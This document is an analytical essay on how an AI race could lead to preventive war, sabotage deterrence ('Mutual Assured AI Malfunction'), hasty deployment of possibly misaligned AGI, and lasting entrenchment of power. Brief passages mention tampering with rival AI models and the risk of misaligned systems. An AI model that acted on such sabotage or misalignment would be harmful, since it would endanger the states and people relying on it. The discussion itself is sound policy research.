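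Eisenhower's worry suggests another motive for attacking. A state might believe it could keep up with its rival, but still attack to try to end the competition rather than pay for it indefinitely. An open-ended race to build data centres could tempt a state in the same way.

### The case for attacking an AI project

Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to a national project to build superintelligence. Their argument has four premises:

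1. Superintelligence would give the first state that had it a decisive advantage.
2. Rival governments believe this.
3. They can see the project coming in time to act.
4. An attack would stop it, at a price they would accept.

If all four hold, a rival must weigh the risk of war against the prospect of permanent insecurity. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the victim would also want to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think a state can race without a serious risk of such an attack only if its rivals fail to grasp what superintelligence means, the project stays secret, or its rivals expect to win the race themselves. In their view, secrecy is probably impossible for a project of this size, and the racing state might lose a race that its rivals expect to win.

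Promises would be unusually weak in this situation. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* observes that states keep many agreements because others could punish them later. A state that no one could retaliate against would lose that reason. An obedient AI would make the problem worse, because it would help its controllers break a treaty as readily as keep one. The essay suggests that AI systems that all sides trust might one day judge disputes and enforce treaties. Such systems, like an AI that puts the law first, would not simply obey their controllers.

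The premises are also hard to satisfy together. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a very rapid leap in capability, since rivals could match a gradual improvement. But a sudden leap gives rivals less warning. An attack makes sense only if they can recognise the project long before it succeeds, yet its military effects would arrive too fast for them to catch up.

### Whether AI would give a decisive advantage

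To impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to prevent nuclear retaliation. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers it possible that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" able to overcome cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Other proposed ways to prevent retaliation include AI that finds every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that intercepts every missile.

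Any of these would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all 200 is only 13%. At 99.9% per warhead, that chance rises to 82%, which still leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one gets through.

Fearon himself doubts that AI will reach this standard. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, because states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. He worries more that AI could spread weapons of mass destruction to many more people and undermine social cohesion. If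 he is right on both counts, misuse might continue to rank above war even while states race.

*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) explains that intelligence has limits in war because opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist loses some of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception, and if French and British generals had seen through it sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AI might identify the best strategy available, but that strategy could still fail.

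Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, both sides quickly developed jamming and netting against drones. An army that relied on AI-controlled machines would have to keep replacing them, so factories and supply lines would limit what it could do. Some computers are physically disconnected from any network, which protects them from remote attack. A military victory also may not produce political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

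These are strong arguments against a quick victory by the first army to use human-level AI. They are weaker when applied to superintelligence, because they are based on the experience of human opponents with roughly comparable technology. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason to be uncertain, but it isn't evidence that a disarming weapon is possible. With current knowledge, a gradual military lead looks more likely than a decisive advantage, at least in the first years after AI matches human experts.

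If Fearon and Weisiger are right, the middle phase may never come. But their doubts do not show that war would rank below the other dangers if that phase did come.

### What rivals would believe and see

Leaders act on what they expect. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts from the premise that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence. That would mean either that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would cease to be a great power.

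It is unclear whether any government expects this today. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they have no experience of it and little concrete evidence. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed state to stop it from doing something that looks harmless. In their view, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

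Despite their doubts, they think leaders would be much more likely to risk war if a rival's AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a smaller shift in power than an intelligence explosion would cause.

Public statements may also lead governments to expect a shift in power before the technology itself gives them reason to. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Katzke and Futerman point to Dario Amodei's call for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Neither statement proves that anyone expects to defeat a nuclear deterrent, but a cautious planner in Beijing or Moscow might still have to consider the possibility.

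Even a government that believed in superintelligence would need to know how close its rival was to building it. Satellites can photograph data centres but cannot show what the computers inside are doing or how capable the resulting models are. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. It adds that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, because attacking an ordinary data centre would look absurd and attacking after the breakthrough would be too late.

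That objection is persuasive as long as AI advances in small steps, because each new model looks much like the last and waiting another month seems safe. It would be less persuasive if governments agreed in advance on a visible sign of danger, or if one side announced that it was near a breakthrough.

### Whether an attack would stop the project

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises the critics' most practical objection, which is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough.

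A few strikes might only delay the project. Developers could move copies of their models to surviving data centres, and the victim would probably spend more on AI afterwards and keep the work more secret. The attacker would then have fought a war and would still face the shift in power it was trying to prevent.

Katzke and Futerman could reply that delay is valuable in a close race. If the attacker is only a few months behind, a strike that delays its rival by a year might put it ahead. But a state that close may also expect to catch up without fighting. The temptation to attack is greatest for a state that is too far behind to win the race but still strong enough to disrupt it.

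### Other ways a shift in power could cause war

A war during an AI race could begin because two governments disagree about who would win, even if neither is trying to destroy the other's data centres. They could disagree because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Secret cyberattacks could make these misjudgements worse, because a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Fearon describes how private information of this kind can lead to war, and this could happen even if nobody was near a decisive advantage.

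Fear of a first strike can also lead to war. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A preventive attacker worries about being weaker in future years, while a pre-emptive attacker worries about losing the advantage of striking first. If a state would win with probability 0.7 by attacking and 0.3 by waiting, striking first is worth 40% of what is at stake, and no agreement is safe unless the two sides' combined losses from war would be at least that large. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes war, because European states had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. States would have no such record of peace with a new technology that suddenly threatened submarines or command systems.

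A race could also lead states to automate more of their nuclear decisions. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, as a precedent that a weakening state might follow. Such automation would leave leaders less time to discover a mistake in a crisis.

Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Fearon explains that territory is hard to bargain over when it is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. A concession over Taiwan could raise the same fear if it changed who could build the most powerful AI. China and the United States might then fight over an old dispute that AI had made harder to settle.

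Slowing AI would ease some of these pressures and prolong others. In the same Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger stems largely from the long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence arrives, when miscalculation is most likely. The commitment problem is instead a reason to favor slower progress, since states can bargain more easily over gradual shifts in power. Both arguments can hold if the pace of AI changes the cause of war more than its probability.

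### Which premise carries most weight

The simplified model can also account for leaders' doubts about the premises. Suppose they think their rival's AI has only some chance of giving the rival a decisive advantage, and that otherwise their odds of winning will stay at 0.5. Suppose too that an attack may fail to stop the project, in which case they fight with the worse odds.

| Leaders' belief that the advantage is real | Chance that an attack stops the project | They fight if war costs less than |
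|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3.55 |
| 50% | 100% | 1.53 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.30 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 100% | They never fight |

Moderate doubt about both premises removes almost 90% of the incentive to attack. This is the best reason to think a deliberate attack on an AI project is unlikely. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires all four of its premises to be true, and each faces serious objections.

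Leaders' belief in the advantage matters most. The table has no column for whether the advantage is real, because leaders who are wrong about it will behave exactly like leaders who are right. Weisiger similarly writes that military AI will be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Belief also affects the other premises, since a government convinced that it was about to lose its independence would spend more on spying, accept weaker evidence and consider weapons that it would otherwise rule out. The difficulty of stopping a project matters almost as much, because even a convinced government has little reason to start a war that would not stop the project.

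War could therefore become the greatest danger even if no state were close to a decisive advantage, as long as enough leaders thought one was. It might not become the greatest danger if a state were about to pull ahead and its rivals did not notice. The claim about the sequence of risks would be more accurate if it referred to what rivals expect.

The leading state may also be the one that attacks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) develops a framework of the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies it to three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one.

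The simplified model gives one reason why. Suppose the leader would win a war today with probability 0.95, but only with probability 0.5 once its rival has caught up. War now is worth 9.5 minus the leader's losses from fighting, and peace is worth at most 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. The leader fights if those losses would be less than 4, so it has a stronger incentive to fight than the declining state had in the original example. A state with much better AI might also expect smaller losses from fighting and more frequent success.

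War could be unlikely and still rank first in the middle phase, since misuse and entrenchment could be even less likely. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that, before looking at the details, one might think AI is as likely to make nuclear war ten times more likely as to make it a tenth as likely, which on average would multiply the risk by about five. But the essay also calls it unclear whether nuclear war, totalitarian lock-in or misaligned AI is the largest danger. The theory of commitment problems gives a good reason to expect the risk of war to rise as a large, sudden shift in power approaches, but it does not show that war would become more likely than every other catastrophe.

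## When the danger of war would be greatest

Suppose that a shift in power really could lead to war between the leading AI state and a rival. According to the sequence claim, the danger peaks when one state is about to pull ahead. That could mean any of four moments, which might be years apart:

- the alarm, when a rival first expects to fall far behind;
- the last chance, when the rival is about to lose its last opportunity to stop or slow the leader's project;
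- the safe strike, when the leader becomes able to attack without suffering serious retaliation;
- the open lead, when everyone can see who is ahead.

When the rival first becomes alarmed by the leader's progress in AI, it has a motive to attack, but it also has time to spend more on its own AI, spy on the leader, offer a deal or wait to see whether its fears come true. These alternatives run out as its last chance to attack approaches. Once the leader can strike safely, the leader mostly decides whether there is a war, and it may get what it wants by threats alone. By the time both sides can see the lead, they no longer disagree about who would win, which removes one cause of war.

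Analysts disagree about how much time would separate these moments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the growth model described earlier, thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI rapidly improves itself (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The last chance and the safe strike might then fall within the same year. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the Perry World House volume, however, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise expects the winner's benefits to build up gradually. If they are right, a rival could still interfere after the leader had built its system, for example by attacking the factories that turned its designs into weapons.

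### Why the last chance is the most dangerous moment

Burdette and Demelash, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, use four variables to assess the risk of preventive attack: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether the attacker thinks conflict is inevitable anyway. As AI advances, the first probably raises the risk and the second lowers it. The rival becomes surer that it is falling behind, but its chance of stopping the leader's project drops as the leader copies its models to more sites and improves its defences.

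Suppose, with invented numbers, that falling behind would harm the rival by 10 units and attacking would harm it by 4. The harm it can expect to avoid by attacking is 10 times the probability it assigns to falling behind if it doesn't attack, times the chance that the attack works. An attack is worthwhile only if this product exceeds 4. The example ignores bargaining, which could persuade the rival to hold back.

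| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack works | 90% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Rival's belief that it will fall behind | 20% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Expected gain from attacking | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Gain if the same beliefs form a year earlier | 3.6 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Gain if the same beliefs form a year later | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

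(The last two rows also assume a belief of 10% in the year before the table starts and 99% in the year after it ends.)

With the original beliefs, an attack is worthwhile only in year 3, just before its chance of success collapses.

Even a rival with good reason to attack today may prefer to wait, because it might learn that its fears were mistaken. Suppose it thinks it has a 50% chance of falling behind and will know in a year whether it has, and suppose an attack would certainly work. If it attacks today, it loses 4. If it waits, it loses only 2 on average, because it would attack only if its fears proved correct. Now suppose the opportunity to attack might disappear during the year. If that happens and the rival's fears prove correct, it loses 10 instead of 4. It should still wait unless the chance of losing the opportunity is more than two-thirds.

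A cautious government will therefore tend to put off a preventive war until it thinks it would lose the option by waiting longer. So the claim that war risk peaks as one state pulls ahead best fits the moment when its rivals have their last chance to attack. Since no government can be sure when its last chance will pass, the danger would probably be spread over the months or years before then.

### Why beliefs set the date

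If the rival in the table forms its beliefs a year earlier, an attack becomes worthwhile in year 2 and remains so in year 3. If it forms them a year later, it never attacks. The technology is the same in every case.

Experts disagree by much more than a year about when AGI will arrive. In the Perry World House volume, published in 2025, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away. These experts define AGI differently, but governments could disagree just as widely. A government that agreed with Kreps might not become alarmed until long after one that agreed with Brundage.

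China's leaders may be slow to see American AI progress as a threat. IAPS reports that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will scale to superintelligence. IAPS also expects Chinese intelligence to follow American progress closely. But even if spies steal test results, China's leaders will still have to interpret them, and may not feel threatened.

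Clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could end such doubts very quickly, and Rendall and colleagues think it would make war much more likely. If that evidence came late, governments would become alarmed at about the same time as they faced their last chance to act, and they would have little time to negotiate.

### What could flatten or move the peak

**Leads that are hard to measure.** Kreps thinks uncertainty causes miscalculation. She points to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore thinks it would be safer for AI to advance quickly, as long as governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power.

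The invented example supports her only in part. It suggests that transparency may make war less likely if a rival is already worried enough to attack, but more likely if it is not. A rival that put the chance of falling behind at 50%, expected to learn nothing more and feared losing its opportunity would attack at once. Good information would reduce the probability of war from 100% to 50%, because the rival would attack only if its fears proved correct. A rival that put the chance at 30% would not attack without further information, so good information would raise the probability of war from zero to 30%.

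A state that can steal the leading country's AI models has less reason to bomb that country's data centres. Brundage cites RAND research which found that leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and then making better use of it. This strategy could indefinitely postpone a rival's alarm about falling behind, but it depends on the leader's poor security. If the leader suddenly secured its models, the rival might conclude that it was about to fall behind and had little time left to interfere.

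In a long race where neither state got far ahead, there might be no obvious last chance to attack, and so no sharp peak in the danger of war. War would not necessarily be less likely overall, because a 0.5% chance each year for 20 years adds up to more than a 2% chance each year for two years.

The current race between the United States and China looks fairly close, although the gap is hard to measure. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so the earlier estimates of how far such models lag, which range from four to eight months, are a rough guide. The estimates exclude any better models that developers in either country keep private. They also exclude computing power, which Brundage expects to be the main limit on states close behind the United States. A country could match the best American model but be able to run far fewer copies of it.

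A gap of four to eight months might be decisive if Aschenbrenner is right that AI will confer power quickly. Jackson thinks a country that reached advanced AI later could still come out ahead if it suffered less from accidents and misuse.

Hiding an AI project delays the rival's alarm, and in the example a delay of one year prevents an attack. But if the rival then discovered the project in year 3, its belief might jump from 40% to 80%, making an attack worthwhile. Secrecy is also difficult. IAPS doubts that American security is good enough to stop China from tracking technical progress inside AI projects.

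### The pressure to deploy early

A state that fears falling behind could rush to deploy its own AI instead of attacking its rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states that can each deploy AGI now or later. Waiting allows more safety research, which makes the AGI more likely to be aligned, but the other state may deploy first.

Let V be the value of aligned AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of its value that goes to the state that comes second. If the AGI is misaligned, each state suffers damage D, whichever of them deployed it. The payoffs from leading (L) and following (F) are

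$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same whether or not a state leads, so it cancels out of the comparison. If S is less than one half, the state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

For example, suppose that I is 10, D is 100, the chance of alignment is 50% and the winner takes everything. If V is 60, leading is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and following is worth −50. Each state would rather deploy first, even though it expects a net loss. A state prefers leading to following when V is above 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 120. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", which widens as D increases.

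Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state can avoid war by not striking first. The more destructive the war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. In Tan's model, waiting gives no protection because the rival deploys instead. If both states could reliably wait, each would get zero in the example, which is better than −30. Tan accepts that cooperation can be stable before a race starts, but assumes this race has already started.

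Obedient AI would eliminate the suicide region. If alignment is certain (π = 1), the shared damage disappears, and in a winner-takes-all race a state benefits from deploying first whenever V exceeds I. States would still hurry, but without risking misalignment. The region could return in another form if deploying first risked provoking a war that would hurt both states equally.

The model does not predict when states would deploy, and Tan leaves the optimal date to future research. If states hurry, power shifts sooner, and a rival has less time between becoming alarmed and its last chance to prevent the shift. But the weaker state could deploy early instead of going to war, if its system were good enough to protect it.

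Tan's discussion of monitoring implies that it would make the early years of the race calmer but leave a dangerous sprint at the end. Early on, a leader that can see that its rival is far behind has no need to rush. Near the end, the state that is behind can see that it is about to lose, and it may deploy an unsafe system in response. Tan also proposes sharing the prize. If the state that came second were sure of half, neither would have a reason to hurry, but that guarantee faces the same commitment problem as any other bargain with a state that is about to become much stronger.

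### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that great powers would disable any AI project that threatened to give a rival dominance. If every government expected this, none would try to race ahead. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and tampering with models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* places the destruction of data centres or chip supplies at the extreme end of the range. The strategy would thus replace a desperate last-chance attack with smaller attacks, or threats of them, much earlier. Its precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These are weak evidence about deterrence between the United States and China, because Iran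 was far weaker than its attackers and Germany was already at war with the Allies.

Stability also requires each side to see what the other is doing and to be able to sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better surveillance and computer security could make covert sabotage impossible, which would leave only missile strikes and make the arrangement dangerously unstable. Deterrence might therefore work well while neither state was close to a decisive advantage, but fail near the last chance to stop one from gaining it. Deterrence would also slow both projects, so it could postpone the peak danger of war without reducing it.

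RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives another reason for doubt. In its model, the United States and China would both achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome if the game is played only once. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. If the model is right, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are correct to expect sabotage, but sabotage may not keep the peace.

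*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. This is also a problem of timing, because a government that cannot recognise its last chance to attack may act too early or miss it.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the AI industry more resilient, which lowers the chance that an attack works. In the invented example, lowering that chance from 60% to 45% in year 3 would reduce the expected gain from 4.8 to 3.6, so an attack would no longer be worthwhile. But defences take time to build, and a rival that was already alarmed might attack before they were finished, so the leader would do better to build them early.

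### Reassuring rivals beforehand

A leader could also try to persuade its rivals that they will survive being weaker. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained the power to do so.

Patell and Guest find that the commitment problem takes two forms here. In the power shift problem, a penalty that looks severe now might seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. In the type shift problem, a government that is sincere now might be replaced, or might change its mind as it gets close to dominance.

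They adapt Fearon's work on signalling to find out which signals could work. Spending money in advance to prove good intentions would achieve little, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war and would spend as much to look harmless. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive state would gain from dominance.

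One of their more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at once.

Patell and Guest also consider AI that would refuse orders to violate another country's sovereignty. Such AI would be an exception to the assumption that AI obeys its controllers. Rivals would also need to check that the United States had no secret system without this restriction, which might require tracking a large share of the country's computing power.

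Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack, even if complete reassurance is impossible. In year 3 of the invented example, the rival's expected gain from attacking is 4.8. If the rival came to believe there was a one-in-four chance that falling behind would not harm it, the gain would drop to 3.6 and an attack would no longer be worthwhile. The reassurance also need not be permanent. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the United States could leave assets with a third party for a fixed period after reaching a certain level of AI, which would give the rival time to recover or negotiate.

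Attempts to reassure other countries can also alarm them. Patell and Guest warn that new limits on AI-derived weapons could lead other countries to think the United States was close to having them. The limits would probably reveal less if the government adopted them well before anyone thought the weapons were near.

### The US-China dialogue and the time left for agreement

The United States and China have taken a first step towards regular talks. Axios reported that, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November.

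A channel for communicating about incidents could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a war at any of the four moments. It would help less if a rival correctly believed that it was running out of time. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk" because a state can give them just as easily whether or not it means them. They still value regular talks, which would let the United States find out whether its rivals feel reassured and renew its assurances as governments change. Officials could also use the talks to negotiate stronger commitments.

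Such commitments may have a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement to hold back AI development. If the trailing state breaks the agreement, the leading state has to detect this and respond before the trailing state catches up. The time available for detection is the trailing state's catch-up time minus the time the leading state needs to put a response in place. As computing power grows, this window shrinks, and monitoring has to become more intensive until it is no longer feasible.

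In the paper's worked example, cooperation fails once the window is shorter than about 6.9 months, even if neither country's interests have changed. If a follower could catch up in eight months and a response took two, the window would be six months, which is too short. Even with a longer window, the agreement could fail if the leader could advance in secret before its rival could respond. Two governments that can verify an agreement today might therefore lose that ability well before the weaker one reaches its last chance to attack.

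## Entrenchment: when it is decided and when it is felt

Once its rivals have missed their last chance to attack, the leading state may become too strong for anyone abroad to resist. According to the sequence claim, entrenchment would be the greatest danger from then on. But a small group could take control of that state years earlier, and the people harmed might not notice until years later. Whether entrenchment comes "afterwards" depends on whether it is dated from the takeover or from when those people notice it.

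### Inequality, dictatorship and temporary leads

A situation, good or bad, is entrenched if people can hardly change it. A very unequal country is not entrenched as long as voters can raise taxes, workers can strike and new companies can overtake old ones. A fairly equal country could be entrenched if one generation built its values into institutions that later generations could not change.

Most dictatorships end. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years after its civil war and chose Juan Carlos, a prince, to carry on his regime. As king, Juan Carlos helped dismantle it instead, and Spain held free elections within two years of Franco's death.

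Leads also end, as the United States' monopoly on atomic bombs did after just four years, when the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. A lead becomes entrenchment only if its holder uses it to gain something that rivals cannot later take back. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. That territory still makes Russia powerful, long after the tsars fell.

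How hard must a situation be to reverse? One definition in *What is lock-in* requires only that some property of the world will very probably persist for a very long time. Similarly, MacAskill and Moorhouse would count a stable world dictatorship as a grave loss even if a revolution remained possible but very unlikely. The difference between an ordinary dictatorship and an entrenched one is therefore a matter of degree, and small differences in the yearly chance of collapse add up to very different lifespans:

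| Chance that a regime falls in a given year | Chance that it lasts 100 years | Chance that it lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

If a regime's yearly chance of falling never changed, it would fall eventually, for the same reason that a constant hazard makes catastrophe certain in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep becoming more secure. But a regime in the middle row would have about a 90% chance of outlasting almost everyone alive today, and lasting that long would count as entrenchment for most purposes.

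### What has ended past regimes

Rulers depend on people who can refuse to serve them. In December 1989 the Romanian army turned against the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and a firing squad killed him three days later. A ruler with an obedient army of machines would not face this danger. If machines also did his office work, he would not need clerks who might leak his plans or delay his orders. Software alone could replace many of the clerks, but replacing soldiers would also take robots, and the factories, fuel and spare parts to build and run them.

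Succession threatens even a ruler whom everyone obeys, because a strong heir may grow impatient and a weak one may lose control. Obedient AI could go on carrying out a ruler's instructions after his death, but someone has to decide whose orders then come first. If the heir's do, the heir can undo the ruler's work, as Juan Carlos did after Franco died. If the dead ruler's instructions take priority, they act as a constitution that binds the heir. A ruler might also postpone succession by living much longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think rapid progress could drastically extend healthy life.

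Citizens have to find one another before they can rebel. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff to watch some 16 million people, or roughly one officer for every 180. It had even more informers, and it still failed to save the regime in 1989. AI could read every message and watch every street camera with a small fraction of that staff. It could also weaken strikes, which work because the state needs the strikers' labor. Polish workers used strikes in the 1980s to force their government to negotiate.

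Foreign armies have removed some of the worst regimes. Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979, after the regime had killed well over a million people. Obedient AI would protect a ruler from invasion only if it gave him a strong defence or left him without serious rivals, so a foreign army could still remove him after the domestic checks on his power were gone.

Citizens and opposition parties could also use obedient AI to expose corruption, organise protests and protect their messages from the police. A ruler gains most from obedient AI if he controls most of the computing power, or if his machines control the streets regardless of what his opponents plan.

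### How values could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution could one day escape all of these dangers. Their argument has four steps:

1. People could preserve a detailed record of almost any set of values. Computers can correct errors in stored data, so the record need not decay. It could also include an AI, or perhaps a digital copy of a human brain, that answers questions about what the founders wanted.
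2. If developers can give AI whatever goals they choose, the institution could staff itself with AI systems that faithfully pursue those values.
3. It could prevent its staff from drifting by comparing copies with one another and with the original, and by replacing any that had changed.
4. If it also had overwhelming economic and military power, no rebel or rival could remove it. It could store copies in many places to survive natural disasters.

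They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This describes what technology would make possible. Somebody would still have to want such an institution and win enough power to build it. The second step follows from the assumption that AI is obedient, and the fourth assumes that the struggle for power is over.

The third step is plausible because a majority vote among copies makes errors much rarer. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of making a particular error, a majority of three copies will make it about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of seven about once in three million. Human governments cannot easily use this safeguard because they cannot copy their most trusted officials.

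The votes help only if the copies err independently, but the copies would all share any ambiguity in the original values. Values can therefore drift even if nobody alters a word of the record. The wording of the Fourteenth Amendment has not changed since 1868, but the Supreme Court held in 1896 that "equal protection of the laws" allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 that it did not allow segregated schools.

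Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman could reply that a digital founder can answer questions that a text leaves open. The institution could restore the founder to the same state each time and ask him the new question. That would make his answers consistent, but he might not understand a question about a world he never knew without learning a great deal, and that learning could change his values. Drift therefore looks like a good objection to the permanence of subtle values, but a weaker one to the permanence of simple values, such as keeping one family in power.

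Rulers may also quarrel with each other. If five generals jointly control an army of obedient machines, each has reason to fear that the others will take it over, and the machines cannot obey all five when their orders conflict. The generals could agree on rules that no single general can change and have AI enforce them, but the machines would then obey the rules instead of the generals. Even a successful plot might only replace one ruler with another. After guards murdered the emperor Caligula in the year 41, some Roman senators hoped to restore the republic, but the guards made his uncle Claudius emperor and the republic never returned. Quarrels among rulers make it less likely that one particular group keeps power, but they may not help everyone else much.

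Finally, if rivals survive, a state that insists on fixed values could fall behind those that adapt, and then have to change or lose. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this problem by assuming that the institution already dominates. Competition might also favour entrenched states. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster, because they can save and reinvest more of what they produce and may ignore environmental rules. If two countries began with equal industry, and one doubled its industry every year while the other took 18 months, the first would have four times as much after six years.

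Holden Karnofsky argues that this may be the most important century in history, but he lists the possibility of societies that stay stable for billions of years among the weakest points of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main treatment of that possibility "pretty hand-wavy". Robin Hanson had criticised him for it on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Such doubts matter a great deal to anyone who weighs entrenchment by the whole future it might destroy, but less to the third proposition, which would hold if regimes lasted for a century or two.

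### Why entrenchment could rank first late

The third proposition is that entrenchment has the highest hazard rate once power has settled. A hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe that has not yet happened, so entrenchment no longer has one if a dictator already has an unshakeable hold on the whole world. The proposition can therefore apply only where power between states has settled but people can still change their government. For example, one state might dominate the world and continue to hold honest elections.

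In that world, the case for the proposition is quite strong. The dominant state has no rival left to fight, and small groups may find it harder to cause mass harm if defences have matured. The state's government could still become a tyranny, and no foreign power could then rescue its citizens. If the chance of tyranny were 0.5% a year, as in the earlier invented example, the cumulative chance would reach 39% over a century.

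People may also place entrenchment last because its losses continue. West Germany and Japan were rich again within a generation of the Second World War, whereas people under an entrenched tyranny would be deprived of freedom every year it lasted, and might reasonably call this the greatest problem of their time. But their suffering in the late phase would not show that entrenchment is most likely to happen then, because it could already have happened earlier.

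### The seizure, the last chance and the harm

An entrenchment can have three dates. The seizure is when a group takes power. The last chance is the last time others could prevent or undo this without sacrificing more than they could bear. The harm begins when people lose something they would otherwise have had.

Entrenchment could be decided decades before it is felt. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a country that is first to build large-scale industry in space. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so such an industry could eventually dwarf everything on Earth. The country might come to dominate all others without fighting them or even making them poorer in absolute terms. Latecomers would still have to lift their equipment out of Earth's gravity.

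A country's seizure of resources in space would at first look like a series of mining and energy projects. Other countries would lose their last chance to stop it when its industry in space became too large for anyone on Earth to challenge. The harm might start a generation later, when the country began to dictate terms, so a government that waited for evidence of harm would act too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that clear international law against exclusive claims would make other countries more likely to step in while they still could.

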